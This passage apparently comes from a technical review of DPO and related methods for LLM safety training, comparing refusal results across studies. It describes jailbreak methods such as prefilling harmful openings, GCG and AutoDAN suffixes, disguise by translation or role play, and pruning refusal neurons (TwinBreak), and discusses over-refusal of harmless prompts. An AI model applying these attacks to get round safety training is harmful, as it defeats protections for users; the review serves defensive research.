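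Yu and colleagues then trained the models with DPO on PKU-SafeRLHF pairs and tested them on three sets of harmful prompts. The third set is 200 harmful requests from XSTest, worded much like the harmless requests in that benchmark.

| Model | HarmBench: before → after | AdvBench: before → after | XSTest, harmful: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 50.3% → 17.0% | 52.9% → 12.7% | 64.5% → 53.0% |
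| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.0% → 0.0% | 7.5% → 0.2% | 61.5% → 1.0% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 39.6% → 16.4% | 30.0% → 5.6% | 66.0% → 26.5% |

For Llama-3-8B, the reduction was 66% on HarmBench and 76% on AdvBench but only 18% on the XSTest prompts. If DPO strengthened an existing tendency to refuse, it did so mainly for recognisably harmful requests. Qwen2.5-7B improved on all three sets but also began refusing about a third of XSTest's harmless prompts.

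The study also trained the models by supervised fine-tuning on written refusals. The HarmBench rate fell to 17.0% for Llama-3-8B, the same as with DPO, and to 0.6% for each of the other two models. Safety gains from supervised fine-tuning can therefore carry over well when the examples are refusals, though the two methods used different data, so these results don't show which is better. Liu and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning made Llama-3-8B no safer, but they had trained on the chosen responses from PKU-SafeRLHF.

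To test whether the circuit matters for training, Yu and colleagues let DPO change only the units in it. This lowered the HarmBench rate in two of the three models. For Llama-3-8B the rate was 0.6%, compared with 17.0% when DPO could change the whole model and 6.9% when it could change only a random set of units of the same size. For Mistral the three rates were 7.5%, 16.4% and 37.7%, and for Qwen2.5-7B all three were zero. On Llama-3-8B the random set also did better than the whole model, which suggests that part of the benefit there came from changing fewer parameters. These DPO figures come from single runs. With supervised fine-tuning, they used four seeds, and the circuit beat the random set in all three models, by 7 to 15 points.

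## Disguised harmful requests, and harmless requests that look harmful

To refuse a harmful request, a model has to recognise the harm and then begin and continue a response that declines to help. A disguise can disrupt either step, so a model may refuse a plain request but answer a disguised version of it.

An attacker may use fiction or translation to hide the harm in a request, support the request with invented evidence or an appeal to authority, encode it, or build up to it over several turns of conversation. Other disguises act on the reply, such as prefilling, in which the attacker writes the first words of a harmful answer and lets the model continue.

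Disguises can also confuse a model, so a low attack success rate isn't always a sign of safety. Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, tested four pretrained models without safety training on disguised versions of SORRY-Bench prompts. Plain requests drew harmful responses 70% to 78% of the time, persuasive rewordings 14% to 19%, and encoded requests at most 4%. The models probably failed to follow many of the altered requests. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, tested four instruction-tuned models with safety training, and three forms of persuasion drew harmful responses 56% to 94% of the time. A model that follows instructions well may therefore be easier to persuade.

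### Safety in the first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues argued in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (first posted in 2024) that safety training mostly changes how a response begins. They compared aligned and unaligned models token by token along harmful answers and found the largest difference in the opening tokens. Once a harmful answer gets past those tokens, safety training does little to stop it.

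In a hypothetical example, a model opens with a refusal 30% of the time and with agreement 70%, and 90% of the agreeable openings lead to a harmful answer, so the attack success rate is 63%. Training then raises refusals to 99% of openings but changes nothing later in the response. The attack success rate falls to 0.9%, which looks excellent on a benchmark of plain requests, but an attacker who supplies the agreeable opening still gets a harmful answer 90% of the time.

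The DPO loss permits this outcome. A response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the margin is also a sum over tokens, and the loss does not depend on where in the response the change occurs. With β at 0.1, a rejected response contributes 2 to the margin whether the log-probability of its first token falls by 20 or the log-probabilities of 100 tokens fall by 0.2 each.

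Two studies have measured where the change occurs after DPO, and their results differ. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, computed the KL divergence between trained and original models at each of the first 20 or so tokens. After DPO, the difference was mainly in the first few. Kumar and colleagues looked further into the response and measured how much training suppressed each token of an unsafe answer:

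suppression at position t = log π_before(yₜ | x, earlier tokens) − log π_after(yₜ | x, earlier tokens)

If a token's probability falls from 20% to 1%, its suppression is 3.0. Across 200 rejected responses from held-out PiKacHHU pairs, standard DPO had a mean suppression of 3.3 between positions 20 and 100, which corresponds to tokens becoming about 27 times less likely. So on responses like those in training, DPO's effect reached well beyond the opening.

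Kumar and colleagues' easy-to-hard curriculum, Staged-Competence, raised mean suppression at these positions to 9.0, which they describe as deeper alignment. But total suppression over the first 128 positions also grew to about three times its value under standard DPO, and suppression between positions 20 and 100 to 2.7 times. The curriculum seems to have strengthened suppression by a similar factor throughout the response, without shifting it towards later tokens.

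Suppressing one unsafe answer doesn't guarantee a refusal, because the lost probability may go to a different unsafe answer. Prefilling the response with an unsafe opening tests more directly whether the model will continue unsafely.

### How DPO-trained models respond to attacks

Kumar and colleagues tested prefilling by supplying the first 20 tokens of known harmful answers to 400 prompts. They also used GCG, which searches for an odd-looking suffix; they found the suffixes on the original releases and applied them to the trained models. Three other attacks adapted to each trained model: BEAST builds a suffix token by token, PAIR uses another language model to rewrite the request repeatedly, and the third improves a suffix by random substitutions.

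The table gives attack success rates averaged over Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Yi-1.5-9B. As before, these were versions whose safeguards other developers had removed.

| Attack | Before training | Standard DPO | Staged-Competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG suffixes found on the original releases | 67.8% | 23.9% | 8.8% |
| Prefilling with 20 tokens | 86.3% | 45.3% | 22.6% |
| Three attacks that adapt to the trained model | – | 39.4% | 24.3% |
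| All five attacks | – | 37.4% | 20.9% |

Standard DPO cut the success of prefilling attacks by 48%, compared with 65% for GCG suffixes and 72% for plain benchmark prompts. It therefore protected less well when the model could not begin with a refusal, as the shallow-alignment argument predicts. But more than half of the prefilled responses counted as safe, so a harmful opening did not always lead to a harmful response. The true rate of recovery may be higher, because the judge assessed the supplied opening together with the continuation and could count a response as harmful even if the model went on to refuse.

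The curriculum's advantage over standard DPO was smaller against adaptive attackers. The curriculum lowered the success rate by 63% for GCG, 50% for prefilling and 38% for the three adaptive attacks. On Qwen3-8B, the adaptive attacks still succeeded about 40% of the time, compared with 49% under standard DPO. Each adaptive attack used only 40 harmful behaviours, so the individual results are less certain than those for GCG and prefilling.

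The prefilling results fit the idea that suppression deep in a response helps a model to recover, but they don't prove it, because Staged-Competence also made the models safer on plain prompts, where recovery from a bad opening matters less. A more direct test would compare models that are equally safe on plain prompts but differ in later suppression.

### Dual-objective optimisation

Zhao, Cai and colleagues blame part of the problem on the DPO loss. They first argue that DPO stops reinforcing the refusal too early, because the weight on each pair shrinks as the margin grows, even if the refusal is still unlikely.

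How early this happens depends on β. When the log-ratios of the two responses differ by 10, the pair's weight has fallen to 0.7% with this study's β of 0.5, but only to 27% with the β of 0.1 used in Kumar and colleagues' experiments. The criticism is therefore strongest for training runs with a high β.

Zhao, Cai and colleagues' second criticism is that DPO does not directly penalise responses outside the preference pair, which they say could allow likelihood displacement. They call this a concern about out-of-distribution generalisation, but their argument is about other responses to a training prompt and doesn't by itself explain why a model would fail on an unfamiliar prompt.

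Their alternative, dual-objective optimisation for refusal (DOOR), replaces the comparison between the two responses with two separate terms:

refusal term = −log π_θ(y⁺ | x, opening of y⁻)

unlearning term = −(2/β) × log σ(−β × log [π_θ(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x)])

The refusal term uses supervised fine-tuning to teach the model to refuse even after a harmful answer has begun. In training, a randomly chosen number of tokens from the harmful answer follow the prompt, and the model learns to refuse from there. For the lock-picking question, the model might see "The first tool you need is" and learn to continue with a refusal. The unlearning term, which comes from an earlier method called negative preference optimisation (NPO), makes the harmful answer less likely, and its effect weakens as that answer becomes rare.

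The refusal term makes a refusal more likely, but its push shrinks as the refusal approaches certainty, since a probability can't exceed 100%. Zhao, Cai and colleagues say the term pushes at a constant rate, which describes only part of its gradient. The useful difference from DPO is that the push depends on how likely the refusal is, not on its lead over the harmful answer. The term would therefore oppose an outcome in which both responses become less likely.

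A weighted version, W-DOOR, gives more influence to the tokens that turn a response into a refusal, such as "cannot". It compares a safer model, π*, with the reference model:

weight of token t = [π*(yₜ) / π_ref(yₜ)]^(1/τ)

Both probabilities depend on the prompt and the earlier tokens. When τ is 5, a token that is 1,000 times as likely under the safer model gets a weight of about 4, while one equally likely under both models gets a weight of 1. The safer model can be trained with DPO, so the method can use DPO to find the important tokens even though it replaces the DPO loss.

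Zhao, Cai and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-2B on prompts from SORRY-Bench and HEx-PHI, and added ordinary instruction examples to preserve general ability. They ran two attacks, GCG and AutoDAN, which searches for more readable jailbreaks, on prompts from HarmBench. The table gives attack success rates for Llama-3-8B. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO also used harmful openings in this comparison.

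| Method | Prefilling | GCG | AutoDAN | Several turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.7% | 30.7% | 19.8% | 52.1% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 7.1% | 14.3% | 13.6% | 51.1% |
| DPO | 21.0% | 13.3% | 13.8% | 52.1% |
| DOOR | 5.5% | 9.3% | 9.5% | 48.9% |
| W-DOOR | 3.4% | 9.3% | 8.8% | 44.7% |
| Representation Rerouting | 33.8% | 4.5% | 0.0% | 21.3% |

Supervised fine-tuning on refusals that follow harmful openings accounts for most of the improvement against prefilling attacks. DPO did worse on these attacks, and after a harmful opening it made safe tokens less likely than in the original model. This supports the claim that DPO is poor at teaching a model to refuse mid-response. But on the two HarmBench attacks, DPO and supervised fine-tuning did about equally well, and DOOR beat both by 4 to 5 points.

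The gradient analysis leaves out the harmful openings to simplify the mathematics, so it doesn't cover the ingredient that mattered most for prefilling.

Resistance to prefilling did not carry over well to conversations that build up to the harm gradually. DPO left the success rate of these attacks unchanged on Llama-3-8B, and W-DOOR lowered it by only 7 points. Zhao, Cai and colleagues suggest this may be because the training data lacked long conversations. Representation Rerouting, an existing method that changes how the model represents harmful content, did much better on such conversations and on the HarmBench attacks, but worse on prefilling. Robustness to prefilling is therefore not a reliable guide to robustness in general, although Zhao, Cai and colleagues treat it as one.

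### Training a model to reason about harm

Changing where in an answer a refusal can start is unlikely to be enough against harmful requests disguised by role play or translation, because these disguises don't supply the opening of the answer. Hu and colleagues suggest that models refuse by matching surface patterns, without working out why a request is harmful.

To test this, they trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the internal numbers of each attention head, a unit that moves information between tokens. One set of probes separated safe answers from unsafe ones, and another separated true answers to reasoning questions from false ones. They then switched off the 10% of heads in the first 11 layers that were most informative about reasoning. Reasoning accuracy fell from just over 60% to about 50%, the level of guessing, while safety accuracy stayed close to 100%.

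Hu and colleagues conclude that refusals don't rely on reasoning, but their probe results are too weak to support that. The reasoning probes were barely better than chance to begin with, while safe and unsafe answers were easy to tell apart at every layer. Switching off a few attention heads would leave plenty of other ways to separate those answers. They report similar results on safety and reasoning benchmarks, which are more relevant because a probe can detect harm even when the model doesn't refuse.

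Their remedy begins with supervised fine-tuning on examples that contain written reasoning followed by an answer. This alone lowered average attack success to between 5% and 8% in four models. About 15% of the remaining failures combined safe reasoning with an unsafe answer, or the reverse. Ordinary DPO treats the whole output as one response, so it can't single out the faulty part.

Alignment-Weighted DPO (AW-DPO) applies the DPO loss to each part separately. The fine-tuned model generates several outputs for each prompt, and a judge scores the harm in the reasoning, the answer and the whole. Outputs whose overall scores differ enough become pairs. The two losses are then combined:

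loss = w_reasoning × DPO loss on the reasoning + w_answer × DPO loss on the answer

The weights on the reasoning and the answer are proportional to how much each differs in harm between the chosen and rejected outputs. If the reasoning differs by 1 point and the answer by 3, the weights are 0.25 and 0.75.

The next table gives attack success rates averaged over plain requests and all 20 disguises, and for translated requests alone:

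| Model | Fine-tuned on refusals, all | DPO, all | DPO, translated | AW-DPO, all | AW-DPO, translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 26.0% | 9.1% | 26.4% | 3.4% | 4.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 11.3% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.2% | 1.0% | 1.8% | 0.8% | 1.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 30.2% | 3.8% | 13.4% | 0.9% | 1.7% |

Ordinary DPO made the two newer Llama models resistant to almost every disguise. Its main weakness was translated requests, and this affected only Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. The preference data probably helped, because its prompts were disguised harmful requests from another collection, WildJailbreak. These results show that safety carries over from some disguises to others, which is easier than carrying over from plain requests to disguised ones.

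The table can't show how much the separate weights contributed, because ordinary DPO started from a model fine-tuned on refusals and AW-DPO started from one fine-tuned on written reasoning. Hu and colleagues also compared the two losses on the same data for Llama-3.1-8B and found AW-DPO better, but DPO had left little room for improvement on that model.

Two further results complicate the case for reasoning. Phi-4-Reasoning and Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus are strong at general reasoning but did much worse on the safety tests than models trained with AW-DPO. And when Hu and colleagues added a marker meant to make their own models skip the reasoning, the models stayed safe. Training on written reasoning may have improved the refusals without making them depend on reasoning when the model answers.

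### Safety that depends on a few neurons

Dashtbani and Dmitrienko study another weakness, which is that anyone who has a model's parameters can look for the neurons most involved in refusal and switch them off. An attack called TwinBreak does this to get round refusals without altering the request. It finds the neurons by comparing the model's activity on pairs of similar harmful and harmless prompts, then removes 1% of the neurons in the affected layers in each of five rounds.

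Their defence, ABS-Align, runs DPO while gradually switching off the neurons that TwinBreak identifies, starting with the most important, so the model has to learn to refuse with the neurons that remain. It restores all the original neurons at the end of training. Yu and colleagues had taken nearly the opposite approach by restricting DPO to a small refusal circuit, but they tested it on plain harmful requests and not against attacks on the circuit after training.

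ABS-Align used only 1,000 preference pairs, from PKU-SafeRLHF. On Gemma-2-2B-IT, the harmfulness score under the TwinBreak attack, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.71 without the defence. DPO without pruning lowered it to 0.52, and DPO with randomly chosen neurons switched off lowered it to 0.50. The full method lowered it to 0.23, so the choice of neurons clearly mattered for this attack.

ABS-Align also helped against ten disguises from SORRY-Bench, although it had trained on none of them:

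| Model | Average attack success, before | After ABS-Align |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B-IT | 41.6% | 13.2% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 48.3% | 17.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 53.1% | 33.0% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 68.8% | 27.2% |

Here, safety learned from PKU-SafeRLHF pairs carried over to disguised requests. It is unclear how much of this came from pruning, because the comparison with unpruned DPO covered only TwinBreak. The improvement also varied by type of disguise. On Qwen-3-4B, the success rate of role play fell from 52% to 7%, while that of requests claiming expert support fell from 94% to 58%.

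In the same study, W-DOOR lowered the average for Gemma-2-2B-IT only from 41.6% to 35.4%, far less than its results on prefilling would suggest.

### Refusing harmless requests

The attack success rate falls if a model gets better at recognising harm, but also if it simply refuses more often. Only a test with harmless prompts can show which has happened.

Attack success rates can be misleading on their own. Deep Refusal, another defence in Dashtbani and Dmitrienko's comparison, lowered the average success rate of the ten disguises on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 48.3% to 21.8%, but it also raised refusals of harmless XSTest prompts from 5% to 48%. ABS-Align reached an attack success rate of 17.8% while refusing 1% of the harmless prompts.

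That 1% is a favourable measurement because the test prompts came from the same benchmark as some of the training data. XSTest has 250 harmless prompts. ABS-Align's training data included 150 of them, and Dashtbani and Dmitrienko tested on the other 100. For Gemma-2-2B-IT, they say that DPO without pruning refused slightly less than the full method, but their table gives 7% for DPO and 4% for the full method. With 100 prompts, the gap is only three responses, whichever method refused less.

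DPO doesn't always cause over-refusal. In Kumar and colleagues' study, standard DPO led to refusal rates on XSTest of 0.1% for Llama-3-8B, 0.0% for Qwen3-8B and 1.6% for Yi-1.5-9B. None of these models tended to refuse much before training. Refusals of XSTest's harmless prompts were far more common with SafeDPO and with Yu and colleagues' DPO-trained Qwen2.5-7B. The starting model and the training data seem to matter as much as the method.

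XSTest results are also hard to compare across studies. Zhao, Cai and colleagues report a refusal rate of 42.2% for Gemma-2-2B before training, while Dashtbani and Dmitrienko report 2% for Gemma-2-2B-IT. The full benchmark includes 200 harmful prompts, 44% of the total. If Zhao, Cai and colleagues included these, their rate counts correct refusals as well as mistaken ones, and the rise to 43.8% after DPO could come from either.

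Results on OR-Bench are less reassuring than the near-zero rates on XSTest. OR-Bench's hard subset has 1,319 harmless prompts that are difficult to tell from harmful ones, and a separate subset has 655 harmful prompts. Liu and colleagues trained versions of Llama-3.2-3B with DPO and several of its variants, then tested them on both subsets. All of these versions often refused the hard harmless prompts. CompassDPO refused more of them than DPO did but fewer than Dr.DPO, and it answered few of the harmful prompts. Liu and colleagues describe over-refusal as an unsolved limitation of their method. A model can do well on XSTest's simple look-alikes, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer program, and still refuse more difficult ones.

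### Losses in general ability

Safety training can also make a model worse at tasks unrelated to harm. In an early example, *Alignment with Preference Optimization Is All You Need for LLM Safety*, Alami, Almansoori and colleagues (2025) trained Falcon 11B, a model from 2024, on a filtered version of PKU-SafeRLHF using DPO and several related methods. The model's safety score, averaged over plain and adversarial prompts, rose from 57.64% to 99.90%, but its general ability fell, particularly in mathematics.

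The safety score counted every response outside six harmful categories as safe, including refusals and nonsense, so a score of 99.90% does not measure how useful the model remained. Alami and colleagues recommended a different loss, noise contrastive alignment, as the best balance between safety and general performance.

Later studies report losses of very different sizes. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible continuation, Zhao, Cai and colleagues found that DPO lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.4% on Llama-3-8B and from 53.6% to 47.8% on Gemma-2-2B. W-DOOR lost less, ending at 57.3% and 50.7%. In Kumar and colleagues' study, Staged-Competence scored 0.9 to 3.0 points below standard DPO on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. This loss comes from the curriculum and adds to any loss from DPO itself.

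Hu and colleagues report that their refusal-trained Mistral-7B fell from 48.3% to 41.5% on MMLU when they applied DPO. The figure is doubtful because the DPO results for Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B have the same average and standard deviation to two decimal places, which suggests a copying error.

The strength of training can matter more than the choice of loss function. Hu and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B with AW-DPO at its best learning rate, which sets the size of each update, and at five times that rate. At the higher rate, MMLU accuracy fell from 48.5% to 26.1%, close to guessing on four-option questions, and average attack success rose from 0.6% to 6.9%.

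## Offline and on-policy training compared on safety

Most of the results so far come from DPO on fixed pairs of responses that other models wrote. Several research groups argue that training on the policy's own fresh responses produces better or more general behaviour. The evidence is hard to interpret because switching from offline to on-policy training usually changes several other things too.

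### Four choices behind two labels

To train on preferences, a developer has to decide who writes the responses, when to sample them, who or what ranks them, and which loss to use. "Offline" specifies only when the responses are sampled. "On-policy" also specifies who writes them, but neither term specifies who or what ranks them or which loss to use.

| Training regime | Who writes the responses | When | Who or what ranks them | Loss |
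|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on a public dataset | Mostly other models | Before training | People or a model | DPO |
| DPO on self-generated pairs | The starting model | Once, before training | Usually a reward model or judge | DPO |
| Iterative DPO | The latest policy | Before each round of training | Usually a reward model or judge | DPO |
| Online DPO | The current policy | At every update | A reward model or automatic check | DPO |
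| PPO or GRPO | The current policy | At every update, or every few | A reward model or automatic check | Based on scores, not pairs |

Suppose a model answers the lock-picking question with a list of tools, and DPO teaches it to stop. During training, it might start telling a story about a burglar who uses the same tools. Offline DPO would miss this story because its pairs were sampled before training. Iterative and online DPO sample new responses as the model changes, so they would include the story and could mark it as rejected.

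Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a variant of PPO without the critic. It samples several responses to one prompt and compares each score with the group's average:

advantage of response y = r(x, y) − average score of the group

If five responses score 1, 1, −1, −1 and −1, the average is −0.2. The two good responses have an advantage of 1.2 and become more likely, while the three bad ones have an advantage of −0.8 and become less likely. If all five have the same score, the model learns nothing from that prompt.

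Training can also fall between offline and online. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) used one copy of the model to generate responses and trained another copy on them. They copied the trained parameters to the generator after every s updates. Training is online when s is 1, offline when the parameters are never copied, and what they call "semi-online" in between.

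People can't label new responses at every update, so online DPO on open-ended requests needs an automatic ranker. This ranker is usually an explicit reward model, which DPO was designed to avoid.

### Seven ways of making safety pairs

*More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct study of who should write the responses in preference pairs. The researchers first used supervised fine-tuning to train six models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, on 50,000 general examples and 50,000 from PKU-SafeRLHF. They then made preference pairs for the same 10,000 PKU-SafeRLHF prompts in seven ways, and trained each model on each set with DPO for three passes, with β at 0.1.

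In three of the seven recipes, a reward model chose the best and worst response from a pool. Depending on the recipe, the pool held the model's own responses, those of all six models, or those of eleven models, including GPT-4o and four larger open models. Three other recipes paired the model's own response, as the rejected one, with a preferred response from GPT-4o, a larger model or the original dataset. The last recipe used the original pairs with their human labels.

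For the test, GPT-4o rated responses to the first 100 AdvBench prompts from 1 to 5 for harm, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack. The table gives attack success rates, with a simple average in the last column:

| How the pairs were made | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B v0.1 | Mistral-7B v0.3 | Qwen2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own responses, ranked by reward model | 10% | 16% | 1% | 3% | 27% | 29% | 14% |
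| Eleven models, ranked by reward model | 25% | 30% | 4% | 5% | 30% | 39% | 22% |
| Original pairs with human labels | 22% | 27% | 4% | 25% | 35% | 41% | 26% |
| Six models, ranked by reward model | 39% | 26% | 3% | 17% | 45% | 40% | 28% |
| GPT-4o's response over the model's own | 53% | 56% | 30% | 52% | 66% | 66% | 54% |
| Larger model's response over the model's own | 47% | 50% | 33% | 62% | 69% | 68% | 55% |
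| Dataset's chosen response over the model's own | 51% | 64% | 31% | 56% | 69% | 68% | 57% |

Pairs made from each model's own responses gave the lowest rate for all six models. Wang and colleagues conclude that models learn safety most effectively from their own outputs. They report a similar pattern when the 10,000 prompts come from HH-RLHF instead.

However, training on text the model didn't write can't by itself explain the worst results. Other models wrote both responses in the human-labelled pairs, yet those pairs led to an average rate of 26%, about half that of the three recipes that paired an outside response with the model's own.

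Those three recipes also choose the preferred response by who wrote it, without checking which response is safer. This is a serious problem when the preferred response comes from PKU-SafeRLHF, where Kumar and colleagues judged 82% of the chosen responses unsafe. If the model's own response is a refusal, such a pair may train it to prefer a harmful answer. This recipe uses the same chosen responses as the human-labelled set, so changing only the rejected ones raised the average from 26% to 57%.

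Wrong labels are a less likely explanation for the GPT-4o pairs, because GPT-4o's responses to most harmful prompts are probably safer. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learned to tell the two sources' styles apart instead of what makes a response safe.

The three recipes with a reward model offer a fairer test of whether it matters which model wrote the responses, since they share the prompts, the ranker and the loss. Among these, training on the model's own responses beat training on the eleven-model pool by an average of 8 points and the six-model pool by 14. These gains are substantial, but much smaller than the 40-point advantage over training on the GPT-4o pairs.

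The best-performing method also depends on an explicit reward model, which Wang and colleagues don't name. The policy generated the responses, but the reward model was used to judge which were safe. Wang and colleagues describe variants in which the reward model ranks a response from GPT-4o or a larger model against the policy's own. Results for these variants would help to separate the effect of which model wrote the responses from the effect of the ranking, but the full table of safety results omits them.

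All seven sets of responses existed before DPO began, so the study compares response authors and rankings only within offline training. It doesn't test whether sampling from the policy as it changes would help further.

### Sampling error and keyword scoring

With only 100 test prompts, some of these differences could be due to chance. Rates of 16% and 27% each have a standard error of about 4 points. The 11-point gap between self-generated and human-labelled pairs on Llama-3.1-8B is therefore a little under twice its standard error, if the two results are treated as independent. The 40-point gap between self-generated and GPT-4o pairs is more than six times its standard error.

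The overall ranking is less likely to be due to chance because the results agree across the six models. But the lead over the eleven-model pool was 3 points or less on three of the six, and a second training run might reverse such small gaps.

The ranking also depends on the scoring method. Wang and colleagues report a second attack success rate based on keywords, which counts a response as harmful unless it contains a stock refusal phrase. By this measure, the eleven-model pool gave a lower rate than the model's own responses on five models and tied on the sixth. The average was 36% for the pool and 54% for the model's own responses.

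The keyword and GPT-4o rates sometimes differ drastically. For Mistral-7B v0.3 trained on its own responses, the keyword rate was 68% and the GPT-4o rate was 3%. A keyword list can miss refusals in unusual wording, and it counts vague or irrelevant answers as harmful. In one example, a model trained on the eleven-model pool begins its refusal with "Sorry, but I can't", whereas the model trained on its own responses calls the instruction inappropriate for the platform. Training on other models' responses may have taught more conventional refusals without making the models safer.

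GPT-4o's judgement is probably the better guide, and the strict cut-off doesn't explain the result. Training on the model's own responses also gave the lowest average harm score for every model, although for Mistral-7B v0.3 the difference was small (1.30, against 1.32 with the eleven-model pool).

Three gaps in the evidence limit what the study shows about unfamiliar inputs. Wang and colleagues describe AdvBench as a jailbreak test, but its prompts are plain harmful requests. They don't report attack success rates before DPO, so it is unclear whether the GPT-4o pairs made the models less safe or failed to make them safer. They also don't measure over-refusal.

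For general ability, they trained separate models on preference pairs for 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts. For each starting model, the seven recipes' average scores on five standard tests differed by at most 2 points. These averages can hide differences in opposite directions on individual tests. Mistral-7B v0.3 scored 50% on TruthfulQA and 37% on MMLU after training on GPT-4o pairs, compared with 39% and 43% after training on its own responses.

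### Fresh responses under the same loss

An earlier study, *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024), compared offline and online training using the same loss, IPO. The offline version trained on a fixed set of preference pairs. The online version trained on responses sampled from the current policy. A preference model trained on the same fixed pairs ranked these responses, so the online version had no extra human labels.

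A policy can look better just because it has moved further from the supervised model it started from, so Tang and colleagues compared policies at equal KL divergence from that model. They measured each policy's win rate against a fixed baseline, using a separate "golden" preference model as the judge.

The four tasks were summarising, general chat, and the helpfulness and harmlessness parts of Anthropic's data. On each task, the win rate first rose with distance from the starting model and then fell. Online training generally did better at the same distance and reached a higher peak on all four tasks. Tang and colleagues searched over settings for the offline version but used fixed settings for the online version, so uneven tuning is unlikely to explain online training's advantage.

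The gap in peak performance between offline and on-policy training was smaller for harmlessness and general chat than for summaries and helpfulness, so on-policy responses did not help most on harmlessness, the task closest to safety training. The harmlessness score came from a preference model rather than an attack success rate, and the comparison did not cover jailbreaks. The comparison also changed the source of the responses and the ranker, as well as the timing.

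Lanchantin and colleagues cite *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu et al., 2024) as evidence that offline DPO trails online methods. But the DPO and PPO runs it compares differ in their loss as well as their data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of online training data.

Lanchantin and colleagues isolated the effect of timing better in their own experiments. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics and on everyday requests from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. Even the offline version used responses from the starting model. Throughout, a program that checked the final answer ranked the mathematics responses, and a reward model ranked the responses to everyday requests.

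The table gives accuracy on Math500, a set of mathematics problems, and the win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of everyday instructions, with GPT-4o as the judge and a correction for length:

| Method | Math500 | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4% | 21.3% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 38.3% |
| Semi-online DPO, refreshed every 100 updates | 58.9% | – |
| Semi-online DPO, refreshed every 10 updates | 57.2% | 59.4% |
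| Semi-online DPO, refreshed every 5 updates | – | 60.7% |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 60.1% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 55.0% |

Offline DPO achieved a little over half of online DPO's gain on Math500 and less than half on AlpacaEval. Occasionally refreshing the training data closed nearly all of the gap. Replacing the DPO loss with GRPO made little difference on mathematics, which suggests that the offline data limited DPO more than its loss did.

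The size of the AlpacaEval gap may partly reflect the length of training. The run made up to 1,500 updates on only 1,000 prompts, or up to about 47 passes. If the offline version reused the same responses on every pass, it had much more opportunity to overfit than models in the safety studies did, since those studies mostly make one to five passes.

None of this training involved harmful requests, and the gains did not carry over between tasks. Online DPO on only everyday requests lowered accuracy on Math500 from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on fresh responses evidently doesn't guarantee good results on unfamiliar kinds of prompt. Researchers could isolate the effect of timing on safety by repeating the experiment with harmful prompts and measuring both attack success and over-refusal.

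### DPO and GRPO on the same harmful prompts

Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2025) used both DPO and GRPO for safety training in *QA-LIGN*. They started with a version of Llama-3.1-8B that another developer had fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests, and used 1,600 plain harmful prompts from WildJailbreak. For DPO, the official Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote the chosen responses and the starting model wrote the rejected ones.

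For GRPO, the model wrote a draft, a short reflection and a revision. A fixed copy of the uncensored model then judged the draft and the revision using up to 167 questions about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Dineen and colleagues combined the three resulting scores as follows:

base reward = the lower of the harmlessness score and the average of all three

Suppose lock-picking instructions score 0.9 for helpfulness, 0.8 for honesty and −0.6 for harmlessness. The average is about 0.37, but the reward is −0.6. A harmful answer therefore can't get a good reward by being useful and accurate.

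The table shows how often each model gave harmful responses, according to Llama-Guard-3-8B, and how often it refused harmless requests. The first row is a simple average across six collections of harmful prompts. The second is an average across seven HarmBench collections, weighted by size.

| Test | Starting model | DPO, 100 updates | DPO, 800 updates | GRPO, 100 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six general safety collections | 73.4% | 61.5% | 34.6% | 26.1% |
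| HarmBench, mostly attack prompts | about 76% | 67.3% | 43.0% | 51.8% |
| Harmless requests refused | 5.0% | 4.8% | 6.5% | 0.7% |

After 100 updates, GRPO made the model much safer than DPO did, with fewer refusals of harmless requests. With 800 updates, DPO did better than GRPO on HarmBench but worse against AutoDAN, with an attack success rate of 80% compared with 53% for GRPO. Dineen and colleagues call the results on the first six collections a near tie between GRPO, at 18.7%, and the longer DPO run, at 18.4%. They weight the collections by number of prompts, and ALERT alone supplies 91% of the prompts.

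Comparing the methods by number of updates also favours GRPO, because each GRPO update takes far more computation than a DPO update. By Dineen and colleagues' formula, scoring five responses to each of 16 prompts on 167 questions takes 13,360 calls to the judge, while DPO needs no judge during training.

The comparison changes all four choices at once. The GRPO model also gets 500 supervised examples of drafting and revising, and an answer format that the DPO model lacks. In every DPO pair, the preferred response comes from another model and the rejected one from the starting model, much as in the recipes that did worst in Wang and colleagues' study. GRPO's lead at 100 updates may therefore be due as much to weak DPO data as to on-policy sampling.

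The safety scores count only the revision. Dineen and colleagues acknowledge that harmful drafts persisted after 100 updates, but expect longer training to improve them. Their reward formula gives a reason to doubt this. When the revision beats the draft, the model receives both base rewards plus ten times the improvement:

total reward = draft + revision + 10 × (revision − draft) = 11 × revision − 9 × draft

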